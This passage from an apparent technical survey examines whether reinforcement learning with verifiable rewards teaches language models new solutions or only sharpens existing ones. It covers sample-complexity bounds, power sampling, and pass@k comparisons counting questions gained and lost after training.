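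At each step, the algorithm samples a response. It makes that response more likely if the reward is 1 and changes nothing if the reward is 0. Since only one response is correct, each rewarded step is identical to a step of supervised training on the correct answer. If the sampled response is correct with probability α, only a fraction α of the steps change the model, so training takes about 1/α times as many steps as supervised training.

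Consider the prompts on which the sampling policy gives the correct response with probability at least α. If these prompts make up a fixed share of the total, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αγ²ε) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to raise the average probability of the correct response on them to 1 − ε.

The learner needs fewer reward queries if it can make several attempts at each prompt. It tries the current policy first and, if that fails, samples up to about 1/α more responses. On average, half of these come from the base model and half are uniformly random tokens. The learner needs this search less often as the policy improves, and the total number of reward queries falls to order (1/α + 1/ε)/γ². With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying 1/γ² drops from 100,000 to 1,100.

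*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* also proves that no learner can do much better in the worst case. Refinements such as subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, therefore can't remove the dependence on 1/α in general. Clipping each update's weight to between 1/ζ and ζ, another common feature of these algorithms, only increases the number of steps needed for the guarantee by a factor of ζ², or 1.44 for ζ = 1.2.

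These guarantees require the chance of sampling the correct response to stay at or above α throughout training. Continuing to draw some responses from the base model ensures this. GRPO samples only from the current policy, so the chance could fall below α if training on some prompts makes correct responses to others rarer. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for a policy-gradient method that samples this way. After training, the model gives the correct response with probability near 1 on a share of prompts close to the base model's average accuracy. If the base model is right 30% of the time, the guarantee covers only about 30% of prompts, though actual results can be better.

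The value of α differs from prompt to prompt, so the cost of lowering the overall error depends on how well the base model does on its weakest prompts. The likelihood quantile measures this. For a target error ε, it is the largest α for which no more than a fraction ε of prompts have a correct-response probability of α or less:

Q(ε) = sup{α : share of prompts with base(correct response) ≤ α is at most ε}

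Suppose the base model gives the correct response with probability 0.2 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on 7%, and 10^−30 on the remaining 3%.

| Target error ε | Likelihood quantile Q(ε) | Average samples for a first success at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10^−30 | 10^30 |

The coverage profile gives the share of cases that a given number of samples would miss. The likelihood quantile works in the other direction. It takes the share of cases that a developer is willing to miss and gives the success probability to plan for. Both are less sensitive to a single bad prompt than the coverage coefficient is.

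Under the lower bound, any learner with outcome rewards may need on the order of 1/(Q(ε)γ²) reward queries to bring its error below ε. If the base model is no better than random on more than a fraction ε of prompts, Q(ε) is V^(−L), and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Even with two possible tokens, an answer of 100 tokens would require around 10^30 queries. A reward of zero rules out only the response the learner tried, so the learner gets little information about which response is correct.

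Better pretraining can't remove this barrier in the worst case. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* shows that with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can leave Q(ε) as low as V^(−L). With substantially more examples, supervised training alone achieves an error of about ε. On these worst-case problems, outcome rewards therefore either require an exponential number of queries or add little to supervised training. The large improvement of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is consistent with this result, because the result concerns the hardest problems that fit the assumptions, and outcome rewards work well wherever α is large enough.

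The paper illustrates the barrier with a small artificial model that produces answers of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The prompts fall into 32 clusters, and at the centres of four of them the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10^−12. After 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards and 1,024 samples per step, none of the four had improved, although prompts that started with higher probabilities did. Around half a million samples would have gone to those four clusters, far too few to expect a single success at the starting probabilities. Progress on the other clusters could in principle have helped, but their centres point in perpendicular directions, which leaves little for the model to transfer. (Feedback after each token did raise the average probability on these four.)

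Evidence from a real language model is weaker. The paper compares Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 samples per problem. The trained model has a higher likelihood quantile over much of the range of ε, but at the lowest values both quantiles are zero. The paper interprets this as a failure to extend the base model's abilities. But a model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, which is far above V^(−L). The paper also ranks the problems separately for each model, so the two models may be failing on different problems.

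### How far the theorems reach

A model that solves a prompt with probability p needs 1/p samples on average to get its first success, whatever the prompt. The stronger conclusions, that no method can avoid such a wait or that it grows exponentially with length, come from problems designed to be hard. Real training differs from these problems in several ways, most of which make learning easier.

Real problems seldom have a single correct response. A proof can have many acceptable wordings, and in RLVR they all earn the reward. If there are 10^12 wordings, each with a probability of 10^−15, the success rate is one in 1,000. Exploration depends on this combined probability, which need not fall quickly with length. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole solution 37% of the time, but if it gets each step right only half the time, its success rate is about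 10^−30. Exponential growth in the number of samples needed is therefore a realistic concern for long problems with many steps that the model often gets wrong.

In real training, learning on one problem can also help with another. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in 1,000, the expected number of attempts to get a first success falls from a million to 1,000. The hard problems that Xie et al. and Foster et al. construct have at most one prompt, so they leave out transfer between prompts. The analysis of policy gradient includes many prompts with shared weights, but its lower bounds cover the worst case, in which success on one prompt may not help on the next.

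Assuming that features are fixed could make the theory either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Updating every layer of a model can create features that connect problems that seemed unrelated, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that deep models behave during fine-tuning as though their features were fixed, so the assumption may be a fair approximation for short training runs.

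The lower bounds also assume that a learner has no tools or outside data, and discovers everything from the model's samples and their rewards. A search engine, a calculator or a textbook can supply information that the model would almost never produce by itself. In the hidden-response problem, one worked example would save about 1/p samples.

The theory makes other assumptions that favour the learner. All three works assume that the available policies include one that is optimal or gives the correct responses, and Xie and colleagues also assume that Online DPO finds the exact best fit in each round. Real training may not meet either assumption. These shortcomings can only make the hard problems harder than the lower bounds show, but they weaken the positive results, such as the guarantee that policy gradient succeeds after about 1/α times as many steps as supervised training.

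The theory also assumes that rewards are accurate, at least on average, and this assumption matters most when correct responses are rare. If a checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong responses and the model answers correctly only once in 10,000 attempts, about ten of every eleven rewarded responses are wrong. More sampling doesn't change that proportion, so training could reinforce mostly errors even after the model has found the right answer.

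## How far a model can improve by sharpening alone

A developer without a reliable reward can still train a model on the probabilities it assigns to responses. This adds no outside information, but it can make good answers easier to produce, because scoring a response takes far less computation than finding the most likely one. A single pass through the model gives a response's probability, whereas finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

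Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, develop a theory of self-training that assumes a model can judge responses better than it can generate them. In their main analysis, the model's score for a response is its log-probability. Suppose a model gives the correct response to some prompt 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 900 wrong responses. A single sample is right 10% of the time, but the most likely of 50 samples is right 99.5% of the time. If the developer then trains the model on that response, the model can learn to give it in one attempt instead of needing 50.

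Sharpening raises the success rate only if the model's most likely response is correct. If one wrong response had a probability of 12%, the same procedure would cut the success rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" narrowly to mean moving probability toward responses that the model itself scores highly. In the broader sense, an outside reward can also determine which existing responses to favour. Their goal is a model that gives the response the original model scored highest with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A probability above 1/2 is often enough, because each token in the response then also has a probability above 1/2 given the earlier ones, so greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, will reproduce the response.

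### Two ways to train on the model's own score

The first algorithm uses supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the base model, computes their log-probabilities and keeps the highest. It then fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept. The coverage it needs depends on

C = average over prompts of 1 / base(most likely response)

C is the average number of draws it takes to see the most likely response. If that response has a probability of 10% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, C is 505. The algorithm needs N to be on the order of C/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its total number of samples grows with C/(δε²). Huang and colleagues prove that when δ is constant, no method that only samples and scores a fixed number of responses per prompt can do much better in the worst case. Adapting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the 1/ε² factor to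 1/ε.

For long responses, C can be very large. If the most likely response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, it appears about once in 140 billion samples. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their results that accept any response with nearly the highest log-probability, and these need much less coverage.

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning, with the base model's log-probability as the reward and the usual KL penalty. The closed form for the target policy then becomes

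target(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1/3, the exponent is 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. To approach this target, the algorithm draws two responses to each prompt from the base model and computes the difference in their log-probabilities. It then adjusts the policy until the difference in the responses' implied rewards, defined as in DPO, matches the difference in log-probabilities.

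This version needs only two responses per prompt, but it makes stronger assumptions. The most likely response must be more likely than every other by some fixed factor, since otherwise their rewards would barely differ. Coverage must also hold for every policy training could produce, not just for the sharpened one. For each such policy, the ratio of its probability to the base model's, averaged over the policy's own responses, must stay below a limit that is at least C. The number of samples grows in proportion to that limit.

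### Whether exploration avoids the need for coverage

Huang and colleagues also prove that the reinforcement learning version can avoid this dependence if it explores deliberately. They replace the fixed set of response pairs with XPO, the exploratory version of DPO. The number of samples then depends on how hard the class of policies is to explore. For linear softmax policies with d features, this number grows polynomially with d, even in examples where C grows exponentially.

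This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because the count, like XPO's earlier guarantee, leaves out the computation needed to find the best policy in each round.

XPO is also given more information here than Foster and colleagues allow. It can look up the base model's probability for any response, including one it has never sampled, and in the linear example it has every response's features in advance.

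Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies, as XPO does, can't both keep the number of labels small and run in polynomial time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with the coverage coefficient. Exploration can therefore reduce the number of responses to score, but neither work shows how to avoid the extra computation that poor coverage requires.

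Huang and colleagues tested the simpler approach by drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most likely one, using several models on mathematics, logic, science and number puzzles. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some of them. Drawing more responses sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak to judge its answers or because the score favoured short responses with too little reasoning.

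Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept some of the gain. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% over greedy decoding on the MATH benchmark, but by only 2% on grade-school problems. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had already done well with best-of-N and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen the model when it answers a question, without training it. They aim to sample whole responses from the power distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability of the response and α is greater than 1. The reinforcement learning algorithm above has the same target, with α = 1 + 1/β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) develops this link.

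Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 40% or B with probability 60%. After A the model always writes X, and after B it writes X, Y or Z equally often. With α = 4, the two methods give very different results:

| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution |
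|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| BX | 20% | 28% | 5% |
| BY | 20% | 28% | 5% |
| BZ | 20% | 28% | 5% |

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.4, followed by only one possible continuation, or B with probability 0.6, split evenly among the responses BX, BY and BZ. Low temperature weights the first tokens by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, which favors B. The power distribution weights whole responses instead, giving A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a total of 3 × 0.2⁴, which favors A. This helps when a likely first step has no likely continuation. It does harm if BX, BY and BZ are three wordings of the same correct answer, because that answer's total probability falls from 60% to 16%.

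Sampling from the power distribution directly would require adding up p^α over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly revise a sample using only relative probabilities:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the response so far and rewrite everything after it.
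3. Accept the rewrite with the probability below, or else keep the old text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, and then start the next block.

The acceptance probability is

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

where q is the probability of proposing each version from the other. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the sampler proposes some rewrites more often than others. If the rewrites came from the base model at its ordinary temperature, the ratio for α = 4 would be (p(new)/p(old))³. The sampler would then always accept a more likely rewrite, and would accept one that was half as likely one time in eight. With enough repetitions the results follow the power distribution, but the number required can grow exponentially with length.

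On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. A copy trained with GRPO on problems from the same source scored 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks unlike the training problems, power sampling beat the GRPO model by 57.3% to 53.7%. The largest win over GRPO that Karan and Du report for power sampling, 73.2% to 13.4% on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, mostly reflects a poor training run, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. They estimate that power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500.

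Later samplers are designed to use computation better by choosing where to start each rewrite. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, observe that random rewrites rarely revisit early choices. If a model picks its proof strategy at token 10 of a 600-token response, fewer than 2% of random rewrites start early enough to change it. Their method starts rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. With five models on four benchmarks, it beat random rewriting in all 20 comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also uses uncertainty to choose where to rewrite.

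### What makes power sampling work

Sharpening doesn't always raise accuracy. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies the gap between the average log-probability of correct responses and that of incorrect ones, both measured under the power distribution. If A is the accuracy at a given α, differentiating it gives

rate of change of A with α = A × (1 − A) × gap

Raising α helps as long as correct responses are more likely on average than incorrect ones. The difference between these averages can change sign as α grows, because the distribution concentrates on fewer responses. If the model's most likely response to a problem is wrong, raising α far enough always leads to failure on that problem.

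In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss tested whether existing samplers follow the power distribution (*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*). They found that with large α, Karan and Du's method accepted almost only rewrites that raised the probability, and then got stuck. They also examined Power-SMC, a faster successor that grows many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies those with the highest weights. It started with 64 partial responses, but within 64 tokens their weights had become so unequal that they were equivalent to about eight. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead estimates how promising each continuation is from a few trial completions, but Talwar and colleagues argue that a single very likely completion dominates that estimate.

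If these samplers mainly search for likely responses, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with two versions of best-of-N. One version generates complete responses at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The other generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most likely. They also fine-tuned models toward the power distribution itself, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. Accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows:

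| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N, complete responses | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N, repeated selection | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned toward p⁴ | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Repeated selection came within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did worse than Power-SMC, but best-of-N with complete responses did slightly better. However, Zhou and colleagues found that best-of-N lost to their own sampler in 11 of 12 comparisons, even with at least as many tokens. A well-designed search can therefore improve on best-of-N, though these comparisons don't show that the improvement comes from following the power distribution more closely.

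The failed fine-tuning run suggests that the exact power distribution can be a poor target. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. If tokens average 90% probability, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, and a 500-token response about 10^−23. Raising both to the fourth power makes the difference far larger. The samplers partly avoid this problem because they don't converge. The instruction-tuned Qwen model did not collapse, probably because chat training had made it more likely to produce answers of a suitable length. Its fine-tuned version had the best results on both benchmarks, including 41.0% on GPQA compared with 35.1% at low temperature.

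### How much of reinforcement learning's gain sharpening explains

Talwar and colleagues did not include a model trained with verifiable rewards. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in the same month in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained three base models with GRPO and ran Karan and Du's power sampling on the same models without that training. The table shows the share of the training gain that power sampling recovered on MATH-500 in this paper and in Karan and Du's. Gains are measured from sampling at a temperature of 0.25 for Karan and Du and 0.6 for Zhang and colleagues.

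| Work and model | Start | Power sampling | After GRPO | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 61% |
| Karan and Du, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 27% |

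These shares depend heavily on the baseline. Karan and Du's rise to 87% and 86% when measured from ordinary sampling, but much of the improvement over that baseline comes from lowering the temperature. Results also vary by model: in tests by Zhou and colleagues, random rewriting improved on low-temperature sampling by 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 2.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from power sampling on harder problems. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the GRPO versions of the two Qwen3 models scored 5.8 to 13.6 points higher than power sampling in the four comparisons. For Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than greedy decoding on both tests. Power sampling also made some long responses degenerate. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

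These results may understate what sharpening can do. Zhang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block was 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more rewrites. On AIME 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that random rewriting beat low-temperature sampling for all five of their models, though every score was below 10%. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs several samplers that use different values of α and exchange responses, and it reports better results than those of models trained with reinforcement learning. Beating a trained model is more impressive when that model is strong, as the Phi-3.5-mini case shows.

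To locate the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues combined Qwen3-4B-Base with its GRPO version. At each token, they compared the two models' top choices. If the choices differed, they used the GRPO model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, this replaced about 4% of tokens and had the following effect:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of GRPO's gain |
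|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| GRPO model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| GRPO model | 19.3% | 100% |

Beginning with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, was enough to give about a third of the gain. Every response in the fourth row also begins with that word, so the later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token in the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit came from choosing tokens that the base model ranked lower. The trained model often writes "Wait" when checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of position reduced accuracy to 4.5%.

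These decisions make up only 4% of tokens, but the combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each had about 250 replacements. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them mattered. The experiment also uses the trained model at every token, so it shows where the gain arises, but not that the base model could have achieved it alone.

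The base model may often sample a token that isn't its first choice. Reinforcement learning could therefore have found most of these tokens in the base model's rollouts and made them more common, which would still be sharpening in the broad sense. But it needed an outside reward to identify them, because the base model's own probabilities favoured other tokens at those positions.

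## How to tell whether reinforcement learning added new solutions

Sharpening and discovery can raise accuracy by the same amount, so a higher score doesn't tell them apart. Researchers instead compare the trained model with its base model over many attempts. Both models get the same questions, number of samples, decoding settings and checker. Each question then falls into one of four groups:

- kept: both models solve it at least once
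- gained: only the trained model solves it
- lost: only the base model solves it
- unsolved: neither model solves it

Wu and colleagues use this sorting and call the four groups preservation, expansion, shrinkage and out of support. It can reveal changes that pass@k misses. In one of their comparisons, a base model and its trained version each solved 12 of 50 language tasks, but only 10 of the 12 were the same. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends that developers report the questions a model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score.

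Chance alone can move questions between groups. If a question has a success rate of 1 in 256 under both models and each model gets 256 attempts, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once. The question then has a 23% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost. A hundred such questions would produce about 23 gains and 23 losses, even though training had not changed their success rates. Because these chance gains and losses balance on average, a large imbalance is better evidence of a real change than either count alone. Sampling the base model twice and comparing the two runs would show how much movement to expect from chance.

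A model can become far more accurate while losing coverage. For example, a base model might solve each of two test questions 10% of the time. After training, it might solve one question 90% of the time and the other only once in 10,000 attempts. Accuracy would rise from 10% to 45%, but the base model would have the higher pass@k from seven attempts onward. With 30,000 attempts per question, the trained model would nearly catch up.

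With a reward of 1 or 0, the closed form for the target policy never makes a correct response less likely, so it doesn't predict a loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues prove that expected pass@k therefore can't fall for any k. If a trained model does lose coverage, the cause must be some difference between real training and the formula, such as learning from a few samples per question or changing parameters that all questions share.

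### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue and colleagues made the comparison that started most of the debate. For mathematics, they compared four Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning. They sampled the base and trained models at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 1,024 attempts per question on the harder tests. The base models were given no worked examples.

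The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. The programming results are particularly useful because a lucky guess rarely passes every unit test.

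For two of the comparisons, Yue and colleagues list which questions each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version both solved 19 questions. The base model alone solved four, the trained model alone solved none, and neither solved the remaining seven. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another trained model and its base model both solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. These counts are too small to establish a net loss by themselves, but they show that the base models could already solve almost everything the trained models solved.

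Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand to check that the base model's late successes weren't all guesses. They looked at questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts:

| Test | Base model: questions with at least one valid solution | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed questions | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
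| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME row leaves out one ambiguous case for the base model. Both models have some lucky answers, but removing them wouldn't put the trained model ahead on these questions.

Yue and colleagues also ran a test using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. They drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from its trained version on each of two AIME problems, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so the base model already assigned them relatively high probability per token.

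This supports sharpening on those two problems, but two problems are too few to show that every reasoning path in the trained model was already in the base model. The best place to look for new reasoning is questions that only the trained model solves, and the test didn't select for those.

### Six algorithms and longer training

To check whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested each version on 821 other Omni-MATH problems. The last column is the base model's pass@256 minus each model's pass@1.

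| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Gap to base pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 points |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 44.0 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.3 |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 45.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 41.1 |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 42.6 |

All six remain more than 40 points short. Yue and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are far from making full use of the base model. But the gap varies by test, from 36 to 43 points on the training problems to 21 to 23 on MATH-500. To close it completely, a model would also have to solve in one attempt every problem that the base model solves in 256, including those the base model solves by luck.

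The pass@256 column is more direct evidence of whether training lost solutions, and its results are mixed. Three of the six trained models slightly exceed the base model on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, and all six exceed it on MATH-500. At this stage of training, accuracy had more than doubled with little or no loss of coverage.

Later in the GRPO run, between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. With 128 prompts per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the training problems, compared with 1.6 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some of the decline in pass@256 may therefore come from repeating a small training set. Adding a weak KL penalty in a separate run didn't prevent the decline. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

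*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines such a decline by tracking questions that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but losses on other questions increasingly offset these gains, so a falling average doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. This test can overstate what training added, because the base model may have failed some of the selected questions by chance. If its true success rate on a question is 1 in 512, then even after 256 failures it has a 39% chance of solving the question at least once in the next 256 attempts, without any training. Running the base model again on the same questions would help estimate how many of the new successes are due to chance.

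### Distillation

Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tested.

This is likely because the teacher's solutions can contain steps the student would almost never sample, while a reward of 1 or 0 can only select among the student's own attempts. But the comparison doesn't control for training data, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount and variety of material each model saw.

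Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, DeepMath-103K, either by supervised fine-tuning or with the reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO, and gave each version 256 attempts per question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the fine-tuned model solved 97 questions that the original model did not, and failed 46 that the original solved. The DAPO model gained 45 and lost 110. On a sixth benchmark, AIME 2024, the DAPO model had a net gain of one question, and the fine-tuned model gained as many as it lost.

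DAPO often did better than fine-tuning when the model had only one attempt at each problem. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning led by 66.9% to 55.2%. Both methods used the same problems, but fine-tuning provided more information about them. It showed the model complete solutions, whereas with DAPO the model received feedback only on whether its own answers were right.

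### Counting gains and losses

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues revised *The Invisible Leash?* around the four groups. They compared released models with their starting points, using up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects. The OLMo comparison used 256. The totals were as follows:

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
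| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, although the models still solve between 88% and 99% of the questions their base models could solve. Chance could explain some of the smaller imbalances. If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as Phi-4-reasoning-plus's would occur about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as OLMo's about one time in seven. ProRL's split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be explained by chance.

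Lucky answers are a more serious concern at these budgets. Random guessing would solve almost every AIME problem in 8,192 attempts, so a base model that varies its answers more has an advantage. But an earlier version of ProRL also lost 37 problems and gained 16 on three programming benchmarks, where guessing rarely works. At least some of the lost coverage therefore seems real.

Coverage can also grow during reinforcement learning. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 training checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret the change as sharpening, because the model could solve nearly all the problems at the start.

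### Where ProRL gained and lost

ProRL is a useful case because its developers designed it to find new solutions. Its totals above leave out Reasoning Gym, the collection of generated puzzles in its training data. Wu and colleagues report those puzzles separately, comparing the first version of ProRL with its base model. On nine types of puzzle, both models solved every puzzle given enough attempts, though their first-attempt accuracy often differed widely. In hard graph colouring, for instance, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

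ProRL stayed ahead on three types and fell behind on three others:

| Puzzle type | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Patterns in a row of digits | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Planning box movements (BoxNet) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
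| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Power functions | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

BoxNet gives the best evidence of new solutions, since the base model was still 15 points behind the trained model after 16,384 attempts. The graph-colouring gain looks more like a very large improvement in sampling efficiency, because the base model's pass@k rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096 and would probably have matched the trained model's with somewhat more attempts.

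Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from combining skills the base model already had but used unreliably. Solving these puzzles requires getting many small operations right in one response, and a reward for complete solutions favours responses that do this. Learning the answer format may also have helped, although Wu and colleagues had corrected for common formatting problems before counting.

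ProRL's coverage of the leg-counting puzzles was 30% after two attempts and still 30% after 1,024, as if it kept giving the same wrong answer to each of the others. The family-relationship result is harder to interpret because the answers are words such as "aunt", and a model with enough attempts will eventually guess correctly without working out the relationship.

Wu and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how predictable solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were under each model (lower perplexity means more predictable). For lost questions, perplexity was higher under ProRL than under the base model, for example 2.12 compared with 1.70 on Claude's solutions to AIME 2024 problems. For gained questions, it was lower. One would expect this pattern if training had moved probability from some valid reasoning to other valid reasoning, but ProRL gained so few mathematics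 questions that the result for gained questions is based on only a handful of cases.

### Varied wording and varied answers

Developers often monitor entropy during training as a sign of whether a model is still exploring. Entropy is zero when a distribution puts all its probability on one option and grows as the probability spreads out. Wu and colleagues distinguish token entropy, the uncertainty about the next token, from answer entropy, the variation among 32 final answers to the same question.

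| Model | Accuracy before and after | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

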